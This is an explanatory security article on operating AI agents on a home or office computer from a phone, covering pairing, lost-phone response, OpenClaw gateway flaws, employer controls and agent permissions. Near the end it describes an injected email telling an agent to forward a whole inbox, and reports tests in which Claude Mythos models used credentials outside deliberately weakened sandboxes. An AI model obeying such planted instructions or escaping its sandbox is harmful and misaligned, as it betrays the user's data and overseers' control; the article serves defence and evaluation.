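In ChatGPT's desktop app, the user chooses between Chat, Work and Codex. Codex keeps its own history, and Remote doesn't add desktop Codex chats to the phone's ordinary chat list, which can look like a fault. In *ChatGpt MacOs app doesn't sync chats inside the projects to web*, Alex887 reported that chats from the Mac app were missing on the web and the iPhone, and that signing out and in again on every device hadn't helped. The person who replied agreed that the situation was confusing and suggested checking whether the chats had been created in Codex.

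The agent also has to choose how to reach a website or a spreadsheet. In ChatGPT, the user can make this choice by typing @ and picking a plugin. One plugin operates desktop programs, and others use a browser. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives the example of finding over-budget categories in Numbers, Apple's spreadsheet program. Claude uses the browser inside its desktop app unless the user prefers Chrome. nanoMuse follows a fixed order, with direct tools first, then web pages and the browser, and the screen as a last resort.

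These choices matter when two programs are signed in to different accounts. A person may have a personal mailbox open in one browser and a work mailbox in another on the same computer, and little on the phone screen would remind them to consider which one the agent will open.

### Missing files, old copies and wrong accounts

A missing file does the least harm because the translator finds out quickly. If her request goes to ChatGPT Work on the phone, the agent has no spreadsheet to open and should ask for one. It could instead create a new expenses file with only last week's tickets, but she would probably notice before the file reached her accountant.

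The old copy on the laptop can cause a worse problem. Suppose she leaves the laptop running at the agency one evening and picks its session by mistake. The agent finds a file with the right name in the right folder, adds last week's tickets below the March entries and attaches the file to an email, all without an error. Her phone shows a finished email with the expected attachment, and unless she opens it, she won't know that months of expenses are missing. The real spreadsheet on the Mac mini still lacks last week's tickets, so both versions are incomplete.

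The same mistake could send the email from the wrong address. If the agent uses the laptop's browser, where her agency mailbox is open, it sends her private accounts to her accountant from an agency address. The agency may then have a copy in its mail system, and she can't easily undo that.

A connector can prevent this, because it often belongs to the assistant account and works the same way whichever computer gets the task. Cowork's email connector, for example, runs on Anthropic's servers. But a connector can also be linked to the wrong account. According to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*, as of November 2026, some apps in Grok Bot accept two accounts, which the user can label "work" and "personal" and then name in a request. Gmail accepts only one mailbox, so a person who connected their work mailbox would have to disconnect it before using a personal one.

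Naming a computer in the request doesn't always send the task there. In Remote Control or Codex, the user chooses the computer by opening a session or selecting a host, so writing "on the Mac mini" in a laptop session won't move the task. At best, the agent might notice the mismatch and point it out.

The translator could check more reliably by telling the agent to reply with the computer's name, the full location of the spreadsheet and the date of its last entry, then wait before changing anything. This takes one extra message and would catch both the missing file and the March copy. She should also check the email's sender address, as well as the recipient's, before she approves it.

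Some preparation at home would reduce the need for these checks. She could name her Remote Control sessions, for example "Mac mini accounts", and Claude Code won't replace those names. She could also delete the March copy, or keep the spreadsheet in a synced folder so both computers have the same version. A laptop that has been asleep all day may still have an older version when it wakes, but a copy a few hours old is a much smaller problem than one from March.

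Using a different assistant account on each computer separates them more strongly, and Anthropic recommends this to people who want to keep work and home apart. If the laptop used a work account, it would not appear when she signed in to her personal account on the phone. However, she might have to pay for two subscriptions, and she would need to switch accounts whenever she wanted to use the laptop. This seems excessive for one spreadsheet but sensible for someone who handles clients' confidential documents.

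### Laptop, always-on machine or remote server

The connected computer is usually an everyday laptop, a dedicated machine that never sleeps, or a remote server. OpenAI advises Codex users to start with the computer where they already use it, and to add another only for continuous access or a different environment. This is convenient because the laptop already has the person's projects, programs and sign-ins, and needs almost no setup.

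The laptop is also the least available of the three. It is carried around, goes to sleep and loses its connection, often when its owner is away from a desk and wants to use it from a phone. It also usually gives the agent access to the most personal material, including years of documents and a browser signed in to nearly everything. The agent's permissions can limit this access, but the user has to set them.

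A dedicated machine solves the availability problem, as long as the power and home broadband stay on. It takes more work at first, because the user has to set up the programs, plugins and credentials the agent needs. For tasks in a browser or a desktop program, OpenAI also tells users to switch on computer use and install its Chrome extension on that machine. The advantage of starting with an empty machine is that it contains only what its owner puts there.

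Many people will lose that benefit by making the dedicated machine convenient. The translator moved all her accounts to the Mac mini, so it exposes about as much as the laptop did, but now day and night. She could reduce the exposure by keeping only her expenses and the accountant's address on it, but she would then have to go back to the laptop for everything else and would probably give up the arrangement within a month.

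A remote development server is a computer, usually in a data centre, that a programmer rents or an employer provides. It rarely sleeps, and it normally holds code and test data but few personal files. OpenAI recommends giving the account that Codex uses there no more access than it needs. For a programmer whose project is already on the server, this option probably exposes the least of the three.

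The phone can reach the server only while the user's own computer is available, because the arrangement OpenAI described in May routes the connection through that computer. If that computer is a laptop and its owner closes the lid, the phone loses access to both the laptop and the server, even though the server is still running. A programmer who wants to reach the server at any hour would also need an always-on computer at home, or a product that connects to the server without one.

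The server would be little use to the translator because she would have to copy her spreadsheet to it and keep the copy up to date. The Mac mini suits her better because it is awake and has the current file. None of these products lets her mark it as the primary machine, so the simplest way to get the same result is to connect only the Mac mini. She would lose access to the laptop from her phone, but it is in her bag for most of the day.

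## Pairing the phone and cutting it off

The translator has now connected only the Mac mini, so every task from her phone goes there. Each product still has to tell her messages from a stranger's. None can directly verify who sent a message, so they rely on evidence that usually points to her, such as knowing her password, holding her phone or having once been at the Mac mini in person. A thief who passes the same checks gets the same control over the computer.

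### What each check proves

The most basic check is that the phone and the computer are signed in to the same account, which is all that Claude Code's Remote Control requires by default. According to Anthropic, as of late November 2026, a session that connects automatically appears only in the owner's Claude apps. A sign-in proves only that someone logged in on that device at some point, perhaps months ago, so someone else could be holding it now.

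Remote Control can also show a QR code, but scanning it only opens the session in the Claude app. The translator could find the same session in the app's list, so the code saves her some searching but adds no security.

Codex pairs a phone with a computer through a QR code. Scanning the code is a real security check because it shows that the person with the phone could see the computer's screen at the time, which a thief in another country normally couldn't. *ChatGPT Web* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026), which tracks changes to the app, lists the pairing as one-to-one in its entry on OpenAI's release notes of 25 June, so each new phone or computer should need its own scan.

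While pairing, the Codex user also completes any extra sign-in step that the account requires. This may be multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof besides the password; single sign-on (SSO), in which an employer's login system confirms the person's identity; or a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces the password and that the user unlocks with a face, fingerprint or PIN. A passkey is hard to steal with a fake website because the user types nothing in. OpenAI warns that passkeys can sync, so a passkey doesn't necessarily prove that a particular device is present. If the translator keeps hers in Apple's iCloud Keychain, it may work on every device signed in to her Apple account, and a thief who got into that account might be able to use it too.

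Anthropic's optional Trusted Devices check was in beta and off by default in late November. Each phone, browser or desktop app must enrol shortly after a full sign-in, and each gets its own credential. Anthropic stores the public key along with the device's name, platform and enrolment time. After enrolment, a user whose last sign-in is more than 18 hours old must confirm with Face ID, Touch ID, Windows Hello or a passkey. This proves more than the other checks because it ties a known device to a recent check of the person using it.

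Remote Control also uses several short-lived credentials, each with a single purpose and its own expiry. A thief who copies one can do little with it, and only for a short time, though the credentials add no further proof of the user's identity. For a similar reason, Remote Control doesn't accept the long-lived tokens that programmers create for automated jobs. Those tokens can only send requests to the model, so a thief who found one in an old script could use up the translator's allowance but couldn't open a Remote Control session.

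Dispatch seems to have the fewest checks. In Anthropic's setup instructions from August, the user clicks "Get started", chooses whether to give Claude access to files and keep the computer awake, and finishes. There is no code to scan, so the shared account appears to be the only link between the two devices. In a table from May, Anthropic told users to "pair" the phone app with the desktop app, which suggests a step like the one in Codex, but the August instructions don't include one.

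### An unlocked phone in someone else's hands

If the translator leaves her phone on the train, unlocked and with the assistant's app open, a passenger who picks it up won't have to sign in or pair it, because she has already done both. The passenger can read her conversations, send new tasks to the Mac mini and approve the agent's permission requests, which arrive on the same phone.

Only a new identity check helps here, and it may come too late. If the owner last confirmed with Face ID at eight in the morning, Trusted Devices would let the phone control her computer until two the next morning, giving a thief plenty of time to have the agent email her accounts to someone else. A shorter limit would be safer, but it would interrupt her every few hours, and she might turn the feature off. Phones also commonly accept a passcode when face recognition fails, so a thief who watched her type it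 could pass the later check.

OpenAI added a lock for individual conversations in October. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), opening a locked chat requires a four-digit PIN or the device's authentication. The lock protects what the translator has already written, but OpenAI doesn't describe it as a barrier to new tasks.

The passenger can also read her email and text messages, which many services use to reset passwords, and so could take over her accounts within minutes. Her best protection is a phone lock that comes on quickly, plus a separate lock on the assistant's app if the phone offers one.

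### A taken-over account

A thief who has taken over her assistant account can sign in from their own browser and, under Remote Control's default settings, view and steer any session connected on the Mac mini without needing her phone.

Trusted Devices works well against one common form of this attack, in which the thief copies the sign-in stored in her browser without learning her password. The thief's device isn't enrolled, so it can't control the session. The feature is weaker against someone who can sign in from scratch, because a full sign-in makes a new device eligible to enrol. Anthropic's November description includes no step in which one of her existing devices must approve the new one, so the enrolment rule is only about as strong as her login.

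Codex's pairing should protect her better, since the thief can't scan a code on a screen in her house. But in May, OpenAI also let one desktop computer control another, and its instructions for adding a computer this way use the settings menu and don't mention a scan. The home computer must already allow other devices to connect, though anyone who has paired a phone has probably turned that on. If desktop control doesn't require a scan, the QR code protects her less than it seems to. OpenAI should state whether a scan is required.

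Besides the computer, the thief would have access to the past conversations and connectors in her account, so they could search her email through the assistant without sending any commands to the Mac mini. They could do this at any hour, whereas someone holding her phone could do it only until she locked the phone.

The most useful defence is therefore a login that is hard to steal. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes a strict, optional setting for personal ChatGPT accounts, as of August 2026. The setting turns off passwords, emailed and texted sign-in codes, and account recovery by email. The user can sign in only with passkeys or with security keys (small hardware devices that do the same job), and has to sign in more often. One enrolment covers both ChatGPT and Codex, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*. The setting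 would also help with the lost phone, because the passenger could no longer get into her account just by opening her mailbox.

The drawback is that she could lock herself out. She needs at least two sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices, and a set of recovery keys that she stores somewhere safe. The second method could be a hardware key that she keeps in a drawer at home. If she has to use a recovery key, OpenAI unlocks the account 48 hours later. That delay gives her time to notice if someone else has used one of her keys, but it would also keep her out in the meantime. If she loses all her sign-in methods and recovery keys, OpenAI's support staff can't reset her password or restore access by email. Even so, the setting seems worth the trouble for someone whose account can operate a computer full of financial records.

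### A compromised relay or gateway

The assistant company's servers check sign-ins and enrolled devices. An intruder who controlled those servers could skip the checks, however careful the user had been with their passkeys. Short-lived credentials would help against an intruder who had only found old credentials in a leaked log, but not against one who could issue new ones.

Some limits on the Mac mini itself would still hold, such as a sandbox that keeps the agent out of certain files. Approval prompts are a weaker defence in this case because the relay carries both the question and her answer, so an intruder might be able to forge the answer.

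End-to-end encryption would prevent that, as long as the phone and computer had exchanged their keys without relying on the relay. *Codex Remote from Beta to GA* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, describes OpenAI's relay as "Noise-encrypted". Developers often use Noise, a framework for building encrypted channels, to encrypt messages all the way from one device to another. If OpenAI uses it that way, someone who broke into the relay could block the translator's commands but not read them or write their own. However, OpenAI's setup guide mentions only a "secure relay layer", so she shouldn't count on end-to-end encryption.

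An intruder in a company's relay could gain access to every computer connected to it, which makes the relay a tempting target. A gateway that the user runs gives access to far fewer machines, but the user has to keep it secure. In early 2026, many OpenClaw users were running insecure gateways.

### OpenClaw's gateway flaws

In late January 2026, researchers at the security firm DepthFirst found a flaw that could give an attacker control of an OpenClaw user's gateway if the user opened a malicious link or website. According to GitLab's advisory database, the attacker could obtain the token that unlocks the gateway, then change its sandbox and tool settings and run commands on the computer. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as high, at 8.8 out of 10. The flaw affected every version before 2026.1.29.

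The attack also affected gateways that accepted connections only from the computer they ran on, which many users would have considered safe. The user's own browser made the outgoing connection that gave away the token, so the attack didn't have to get through the router.

The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the first public disclosure to 3 February, shortly after the fix, but the official US record, NIST's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), appeared on 1 February. Either way, users had very little time to install the fix before the flaw became public. Updating may not have been enough for someone who had already opened a malicious page, because a stolen token can keep working until the owner replaces it.

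GitLab's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* (2026), published on 17 February, describes a second flaw, which could let the gateway skip the device check when a connection presented a token that the gateway had not yet validated. The advisory links to version 2026.2.2 for the fix. Checking both a token and a device is a sound design because a thief then has to steal two things, but this flaw weakened that protection.

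Thousands of users had made their OpenClaw gateways reachable from the whole internet. OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access, so these users had changed the default or set up a server without following the advice. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the internet-scanning company Censys reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January. It found them by searching for web pages with the title of OpenClaw's control panel under either of the project's two earlier names. A match shows that strangers could see the control panel, but not that they could log in.

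SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security, published a higher count on 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, with 63% of them vulnerable. Some addresses therefore had more than one installation, so 40,214 overstates the number of separate places an attacker could reach. The firm also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that OpenClaw caused those breaches.

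Later reports gave far higher counts. Penligent, a security company that compared the counts, traced figures of more than 135,000 and then more than 220,000 to reports of SecurityScorecard's live tally. Another firm, Bitsight, found more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. The lower figures are easier to interpret because they come with a date or a short period. An estimate of tens of thousands of exposed gateways in early February seems well supported. It is less clear how many were on home computers, since an address could equally belong to a rented server.

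The security firm Hunt.io pointed out in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) that the control panels of these gateways store credentials for several AI services. An intruder who got into one could use those credentials elsewhere, in addition to accessing the computer.

Anyone can scan the internet for badly configured OpenClaw gateways and read OpenClaw's code for flaws, but outsiders have no similar way to inspect the relays that Anthropic and OpenAI run. These counts therefore don't show that OpenClaw is less safe than a company's relay, where a weakness could affect many more people at once.

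### When a chat account is the key

Like OpenClaw, Claude Code can take instructions through ordinary chat apps. Its Channels feature forwards messages from Telegram, Discord or iMessage to a session on the user's computer, so there is no new app to learn. But if the translator set it up, anyone who got into her chat account could send instructions to the Mac mini without touching her Claude account.

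A list of permitted senders is the usual defence. The program that receives the chat messages checks each sender's account against the list and drops messages from any other account before they reach the agent. Without a list, a stranger who found the bot's name could send messages to the agent.

The list of approved accounts should use the permanent account number that the chat service assigns, because anyone can copy a display name and profile picture. In a group, the program should check who wrote each message. If it checks only the group, every member can command the computer, including people who join later. The owner should add accounts at the computer itself, so that nobody can get onto the list just by sending a message. Before relying on the list, the owner can test it by asking an unlisted friend to message the bot and checking that nothing happens.

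Even a perfect list can confirm only that a message came from a particular chat account, which may be much easier to steal than an assistant account with a passkey. Some chat services let people sign in with a code sent by text message, so a thief who persuades the phone company to move the translator's number to a new SIM card could receive the code. A thief could also use an old tablet that is still signed in to the chat app.

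Trusted Devices probably doesn't help with this. Anthropic applies it to people who view or steer Remote Control sessions from its website, phone apps or desktop app, and doesn't mention chat apps. The translator could enrol her phone, confirm with Face ID every day and still leave a second way in through Telegram. She would be safer using only the Claude app, so a chat app is worth adding only if it does something for her that the Claude app can't.

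### Cutting off a lost phone

Suppose the translator reaches the agency and finds that her phone is gone. She has her laptop, but the Mac mini is at home with a session running. She should first lock the phone through Apple's or Google's lost-device service, since that may shut the thief out of everything at once. The lock takes effect only when the phone is online, so she shouldn't wait to see whether it worked.

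Next, she should stop the session. With Remote Control, she can end or archive it from a browser on her laptop, which disconnects the phone but may not stop a task already under way. If she started Claude Code in server mode, the program on the Mac mini keeps waiting for new connections, so the thief might be able to open another session.

It is therefore better to close the program on the computer as well. If someone is at home, she can ask them to quit Claude and Codex or turn off the Mac mini, which cuts off Remote Control, Codex and Dispatch together. A Cowork session in the cloud could still use her email connector, so she has to stop that session separately. When she gets home, she should check whether Claude Code is set to connect automatically, because if it is, the next session she opens will be available to the phone again. The `disableRemoteControl` setting turns Remote Control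 off entirely.

The third step is to remove the phone from each product's list of devices. If she uses Trusted Devices, she can remove the phone in her Claude account settings, and its credential stops working immediately. The phone can enrol again after a fresh sign-in, so this keeps the thief out only if they can't sign in as her. For Codex, OpenAI's May instructions put the list of connected devices in the settings on the computer, which doesn't help someone who is an hour from home. *Codex CLI Remote Control and Mobile Pairing* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an update, available by June, that lets users list connected controllers and revoke their access from the command line or the ChatGPT phone app.

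Anthropic advises users to "know how to quickly disconnect or revoke access" before they switch on Dispatch, but its August help article doesn't give the steps. Closing the desktop app stops Dispatch from working, and signing the phone out of the Claude account should break the link. Anthropic should list the steps, because people will look for them when they are in a hurry.

Then she should end her account sessions. In ChatGPT's security settings, she can log out one device or all of them. According to OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*, as of June 2026, logging out everywhere can take up to 30 minutes. That delay gives a thief time to act, which is a good reason to shut down the computer first. The feature doesn't cover Codex sessions started from the command line or apps she has connected to her account. It is also unavailable to anyone whose account is linked to an employer's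 single sign-on.

Before she logs anything out, she should take a screenshot of the session list. The list can show each device's approximate location and sign-in time, but not sessions that have recently signed out. If a stranger had signed in from another city, logging everyone out would remove her clearest evidence of it. She should do the same with Anthropic's list of trusted devices, where an enrolment date after the phone disappeared would be a bad sign.

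She should also change the passwords for her assistant account and her email, and check that nobody has added a sign-in method. If the assistant account allows recovery by email, she should secure the email first, because a thief who still has access to the mailbox can undo the other changes. If she uses a chat app to command the computer, she also needs to sign the lost phone out of the app and remove the phone's chat account from the list of permitted senders.

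None of this replaces the credentials the agent could use. If the thief sent even one task, the agent may have read passwords saved in files or keys for other services, and those still work after the phone is gone. The translator should change any the agent could have opened, starting with those for her bank and email. She should also cancel each connector's access on the site of the service it connects to, then authorise it again. An OpenClaw user would also replace the gateway's token and the keys for any AI services stored there.

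The logs are worth reading closely only after that. The conversation on her assistant account should show which tasks arrived after she lost the phone, and the session on the Mac mini should show which files the agent opened. A thief may have deleted conversations, so she should compare the two and also check her sent email. Pluto Security found that Dispatch's logs on the computer don't record which device sent a command, so the time of each message may be her best clue.

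If there is no sign that anyone used the phone, she can reasonably leave her passwords unchanged, provided the phone was locked when she lost it and she locked it remotely within minutes. If it was unlocked, replacing a dozen passwords is worth the tedium, because dealing with a thief who has them would be much worse.

### What an employer can block

Staff at the agency where the translator works could use phones to control office computers that hold clients' confidential documents, and the agency would be responsible if one of those phones went missing.

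Anthropic leaves Remote Control off by default on its Team and Enterprise plans, and an account owner has to switch it on. On Enterprise plans that use custom roles, each person also needs separate permissions for cloud sessions and Remote Control. Organisations that use Anthropic's zero data retention option or its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, can't enable Remote Control. In May, OpenAI said that an administrator may need to enable remote access before someone on a company workspace can connect a phone.

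These switches apply to the company's accounts, so they may not stop an employee who signs in to a personal account on an office computer. Stopping that requires a block on the device, such as Anthropic's `disableRemoteControl` setting, which works however the person has signed in. Administrators can deliver such settings with mobile device management (MDM), software that enforces an employer's rules on its computers and phones.

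GitHub added a similar control for Copilot in July. According to *Limit remote control to managed devices* (2026), an employer can allow remote control on a computer, block it, or require single sign-on. The employer can apply the rule to user accounts or, through MDM, to particular machines. The agency could therefore let programmers control a test machine from their phones while blocking remote control on the accounting computers.

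On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can also require enrolment by turning on Trusted Devices for everyone, but not for a single team or project. Cowork has its own version for cloud sessions, which requires an enrolled device and a recent sign-in, as Anthropic described it in October. For Remote Control, the requirement applies only to sessions that start after the owner turns it on. If the agency turned it on because a phone had just gone missing, that phone would still have access to any session already running until the session ended. The administrator would do better to use "Sign out everywhere", which revokes every session and enrolled device for one employee. Anthropic's Remote Control guide offers this option for an employee who can't sign in, but describes no equivalent for an individual subscriber who can't sign in.

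Turning Remote Control off for the whole organisation also takes time to reach open sessions. Claude Code disconnects when it detects the new policy, but an open session checks for changes only about once an hour.

If Claude Code can't download an employer's policy and has no saved copy, it keeps Remote Control off until it can check. In June, Codex did the opposite with a related set of rules. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* says Codex applies rules from the cloud on a "best-effort basis" and carries on without them if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy. Those rules govern what the agent may do, such as whether it can use the screen or skip approval, and not who may connect from a phone. But they would limit the damage a thief could do, so it would be unwise to rely on cloud rules that may not load when the network fails. Administrators can avoid this by installing the rules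 on each computer, through MDM or as a system file.

Even then, a rule may not apply to everyone it should. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* distinguishes requirements, which staff can't relax, from defaults, which they can change. ChatGPT processes a company's policies from top to bottom, and a policy can be set to make it skip all those below. If the agency gave its project managers such a policy and forgot to include the ban on computer use, the company-wide ban further down would not apply to them. OpenAI lets administrators preview the policy for a chosen user, and they should do this for at least one person in each group before saving.

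## What the agent can open, use and change on the computer

Once the translator's request has passed the account and device checks, the agent starts work on the Mac mini. The job requires one spreadsheet, a few PDF tickets and an email. The computer also holds her clients' documents, several years of tax returns and a browser signed in to nearly all her accounts. How much of this the agent can reach depends on which kinds of access she has allowed.

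Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, revised after the October move to the cloud, sorts an agent's tools into read tools and write tools. Read tools let the agent see things, such as an inbox or a screenshot, and write tools let it change things, for example by deleting a file or clicking a button. The damage from a mistake depends on the combination of the two, so it helps to consider both what the agent can see and what it can do through each route.

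### Connected folders and connectors

A connected folder is usually the narrowest route, because the desktop app refuses requests for files outside it. Under Cowork's earlier design, Pluto Security found that each folder needed its own approval and that the agent asked five times in one session. Someone tired of approving folders may connect the whole home folder, which includes the hidden folders where programs keep keys and settings.

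Inside a connected folder, the agent can read, change and delete files. Cowork always asks before permanently deleting a file. Anthropic doesn't mention a similar check before the agent overwrites one, so the agent might save the spreadsheet with half the rows missing without asking the translator first. The company recommends using a dedicated working folder and backing up anything important.

It also advises against sharing sensitive files such as financial documents. Taken literally, that would rule out her request, although Anthropic lists summarizing a local spreadsheet as a typical job for Dispatch. A list of train fares is probably fine, but she should keep her bank statements in another folder.

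A connector gives the agent access to an online service instead of part of the disk. The service sets the available permissions, such as reading or sending mail, and the user accepts them when she authorises the link. These permissions are often broad, and an email connector may well open the whole mailbox. The exposure then depends on what the account holds, and ten years of email can reveal far more than a folder with one spreadsheet in it.

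### Tool servers and shell commands

Many assistants support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data. A local MCP server is a small program on the user's computer that gives the model a list of operations, such as looking up a client in an invoicing program. The model can use only the listed operations, but the server runs with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. Its developer decides which files it opens, and the connected-folder rules don't apply to it. The user's main chance to limit it is when she decides whether to install it.

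Anthropic says that local MCP servers don't run in cloud sessions. But it also says that if an employer disables these servers on a computer, cloud sessions can use only the folder-limited file tools on that computer, which implies that the sessions could otherwise use more. Both statements could be true if the server runs on the computer and the cloud session calls it through the desktop app. Until Anthropic clarifies this, it is safer to assume that a cloud session can use any local server the user has installed.

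A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, such as one to copy a folder or start a program. What it can access depends on where it runs. Cowork runs commands in an isolated environment, but Remote Control runs them directly on the computer, under the user's account. Unless something else blocks it, a command run through Remote Control can open any file the user can.

As of May 2026, Anthropic offered an optional sandbox for Remote Control that restricts file and network access, which was off by default. Users could turn it on when starting server mode, but not when adding Remote Control to a session already in progress. For Codex, OpenAI says that the computer's sandbox and approval rules still apply when instructions come from a phone.

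### The signed-in browser

In the version of Cowork that Pluto Security examined, the agent browsed in the owner's own copy of Chrome. The agent's tabs were in a separate group, which made them easy to spot, but they shared cookies with all the other tabs. Cookies are small pieces of stored data that websites use to recognise someone who has already signed in.

The agent therefore doesn't need the translator's password to act as her. If she is signed in to the rail company's website, the agent can download her receipts, but it could also cancel a journey or buy one with the card she saved there. A passkey wouldn't prevent this because it protects the sign-in, which she has already completed. The website sets most of the remaining limits, such as requiring the password again to change bank details.

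Anthropic says that limits on a sandbox's internet access don't cover MCP servers, Chrome or the tools that search the web and fetch pages. A site that is blocked for code in the sandbox may therefore still open in the browser.

The translator can limit this access by making a second Chrome profile, which has its own cookies and saved passwords. If she installs the Claude extension only in that profile and uses it to sign in only to the rail company's site, the agent can get her receipts without access to her other accounts.

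### Computer use

Computer use is the widest route because it can reach almost any program with a window. Google added it to the Gemini app for Mac on 19 November (Friedman, 2026, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*). According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude uses it as a last resort, after connectors and the browser, partly because it is slower and makes more errors.

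On a Mac, the owner must grant two system permissions: Accessibility, which lets Claude click and type, and Screen Recording, which lets it see the screen. Both permissions apply to all programs on the screen, so Anthropic's software sets the narrower limits. Claude asks before using each program, and the desktop app lets the user block particular programs. In Claude Code, an approval lasts for the session, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. Pluto Security found a 30-minute limit on computer use in Dispatch.

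Claude Code also limits what Claude can do in some approved programs. Claude can only view browsers and trading platforms, and can only click in terminals and programming tools, but it has full control of other approved programs. The Cowork guide says that trading and cryptocurrency programs are blocked by default, so the two products may differ. Adding a trading program to the blocklist is safer, because view-only access would still show the agent the balance.

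Approving one program can give the agent access to more than that program. Anthropic warns that approving Finder, the Mac's file manager, lets Claude read or write any file, and that approving a terminal is equivalent to giving it shell access. If the translator connects only her accounts folder but later approves Finder, the agent can open files outside that folder. A click can also affect a program she never approved. If Claude follows a link in her email program, the page may open in Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing that window but can't stop the page from loading.

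Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky actions such as moving money, but tells users to block sensitive programs rather than rely on this training. It strongly advises against managing financial accounts with computer use.

### Reading a secret and using it

An agent reads a secret when it opens a file, web page or screenshot that contains it. It can also use a secret it has never seen if another program handles the secret on its behalf. For example, the browser sends cookies to websites for the agent. Similarly, a helper program can hold an SSH key, a file that proves to a remote server who is connecting, and answer the server's challenge, so the agent can log in without seeing the key.

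When the agent reads a file, it can leave a copy of the contents in its logs. Pluto Security found that Cowork's logs on the Mac contained complete records of tool calls, that any program on the computer could read them, and that some remained after the user deleted the session. If the agent opened a file containing a password months ago, the password could still be in a log.

When an agent can use a secret without possessing it, the user can usually end its access by signing out, but she can't take back an email it has already sent. The agent can also sometimes use its access to obtain a password. If it can read her mailbox, for example, it could request a password reset for another service, open the link and set a new password.

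Being able to use something without possessing it also creates the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an incident with a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in the same folder, which overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler had permission to write there.

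An AI agent is unusually easy to trick into misusing its access because its instructions and the material it reads both arrive as text. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. While searching the inbox, the agent could come across a malicious message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The email service would accept the command because it comes from an agent the owner authorised.

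One defence is to work out from each request which tools the agent needs and block the rest. Geambasu and colleagues point out that this can block too much. If Bob's email links to an online document with the booking details, an agent without permission to open documents can't read them. It can also block too little, because an agent with only the right tools may still trust an email from the wrong Bob.

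They propose that software teams, largely made up of AI agents, build and test a fixed procedure for each common job, which many people could then reuse. For the booking, it might be a button beside the email that works only with trusted travel sites and does nothing until the user clicks it. They give no results to show that this works better. The approach would suit the translator's request unusually well because she always sends the same kind of file to the same accountant. A procedure that could email only that address would give a stranger much less to exploit.

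### The credentials on an ordinary computer

Most people have more credentials on their computer than they remember. The table shows where these are usually stored and which routes could expose them if nothing else blocks access.

| Credential | Usual location | Routes that could read it | Routes that could use it unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser sessions | Cookies in the browser's own folder, often encrypted | Shell commands without a sandbox, local MCP servers | Signed-in browser; computer use, where it can click in a browser |
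| Saved passwords | An encrypted store in the browser or operating system | Computer use, if a password is visible on screen | Signed-in browser, through autofill |
| SSH keys | A hidden folder inside the home folder | A connected home folder, shell commands without a sandbox, local MCP servers | Shell commands without a sandbox |
| API tokens, which let programs use online services | Settings files, often in plain text | A connected folder that contains the file, shell commands, local MCP servers | Programs that load the settings file |
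| Cowork's connector tokens | Anthropic's servers | None of the routes on the computer | Connectors |

API tokens are probably the easiest to expose by accident. Programmers often keep them in the project folder, which they also give the agent access to. A sandbox that confines the agent to that folder wouldn't protect the tokens in it.

According to OpenAI, a Codex task sent from the phone uses the host computer's credentials. For a browser session, those credentials largely stay on the host, so a thief who copied everything stored on the user's phone wouldn't find the cookie for the user's bank. But a thief who could send Codex a message could still use that cookie through the host.

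A password or token leaves the host once the agent opens a file that contains it, because the file's text then goes to the model on the company's servers. Connector tokens may never have been on the host. Even when credentials do stay on the host, the translator still needs to know who can cause the agent to use them.

### What the sandboxes enclose

Local Cowork sessions, which are still used for older tasks and in some company installations, run shell commands and the agent's own code in a virtual machine. Pluto Security found that the virtual machine's main service had full administrator rights and that the machine had no firewall rules of its own. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the boundary around the virtual machine and from network controls. The network controls worked in Pluto's tests, where commands couldn't open a network connection directly and a request to a site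 not on the approved list failed.

The file tools and the local MCP servers ran outside the virtual machine, alongside the agent loop. Anthropic notes that Claude can still read and write files if the virtual machine fails to start. The virtual machine protected the Mac from harmful scripts, but permission checks in the app determined which documents the agent could edit.

The cloud sandbox isolates code further from the home computer. It never holds connector tokens, and its temporary credentials expire within hours. But Anthropic says this isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does," and the agent can still access connected folders and connectors.

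These protections don't cover computer use, because it is meant to operate programs on the real desktop. When Claude clicks a button in a spreadsheet program, that program runs with all of its usual access, even if shell commands are sandboxed.

### A test with weakened sandboxes

Even a well-designed sandbox can have a flaw, so it matters whether the agent exploits it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

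Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described an Anthropic test that appears to be the same one or a closely related one. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), gives more detail. Anthropic built 26 flawed sandboxes and ran more than 1,700 scenarios in them. Each scenario gave the model a routine system maintenance task and placed something useful, such as a file or a credential, outside the sandbox. The instructions might stress urgency, but they never told or allowed the model to leave the sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox surrounded the whole test.

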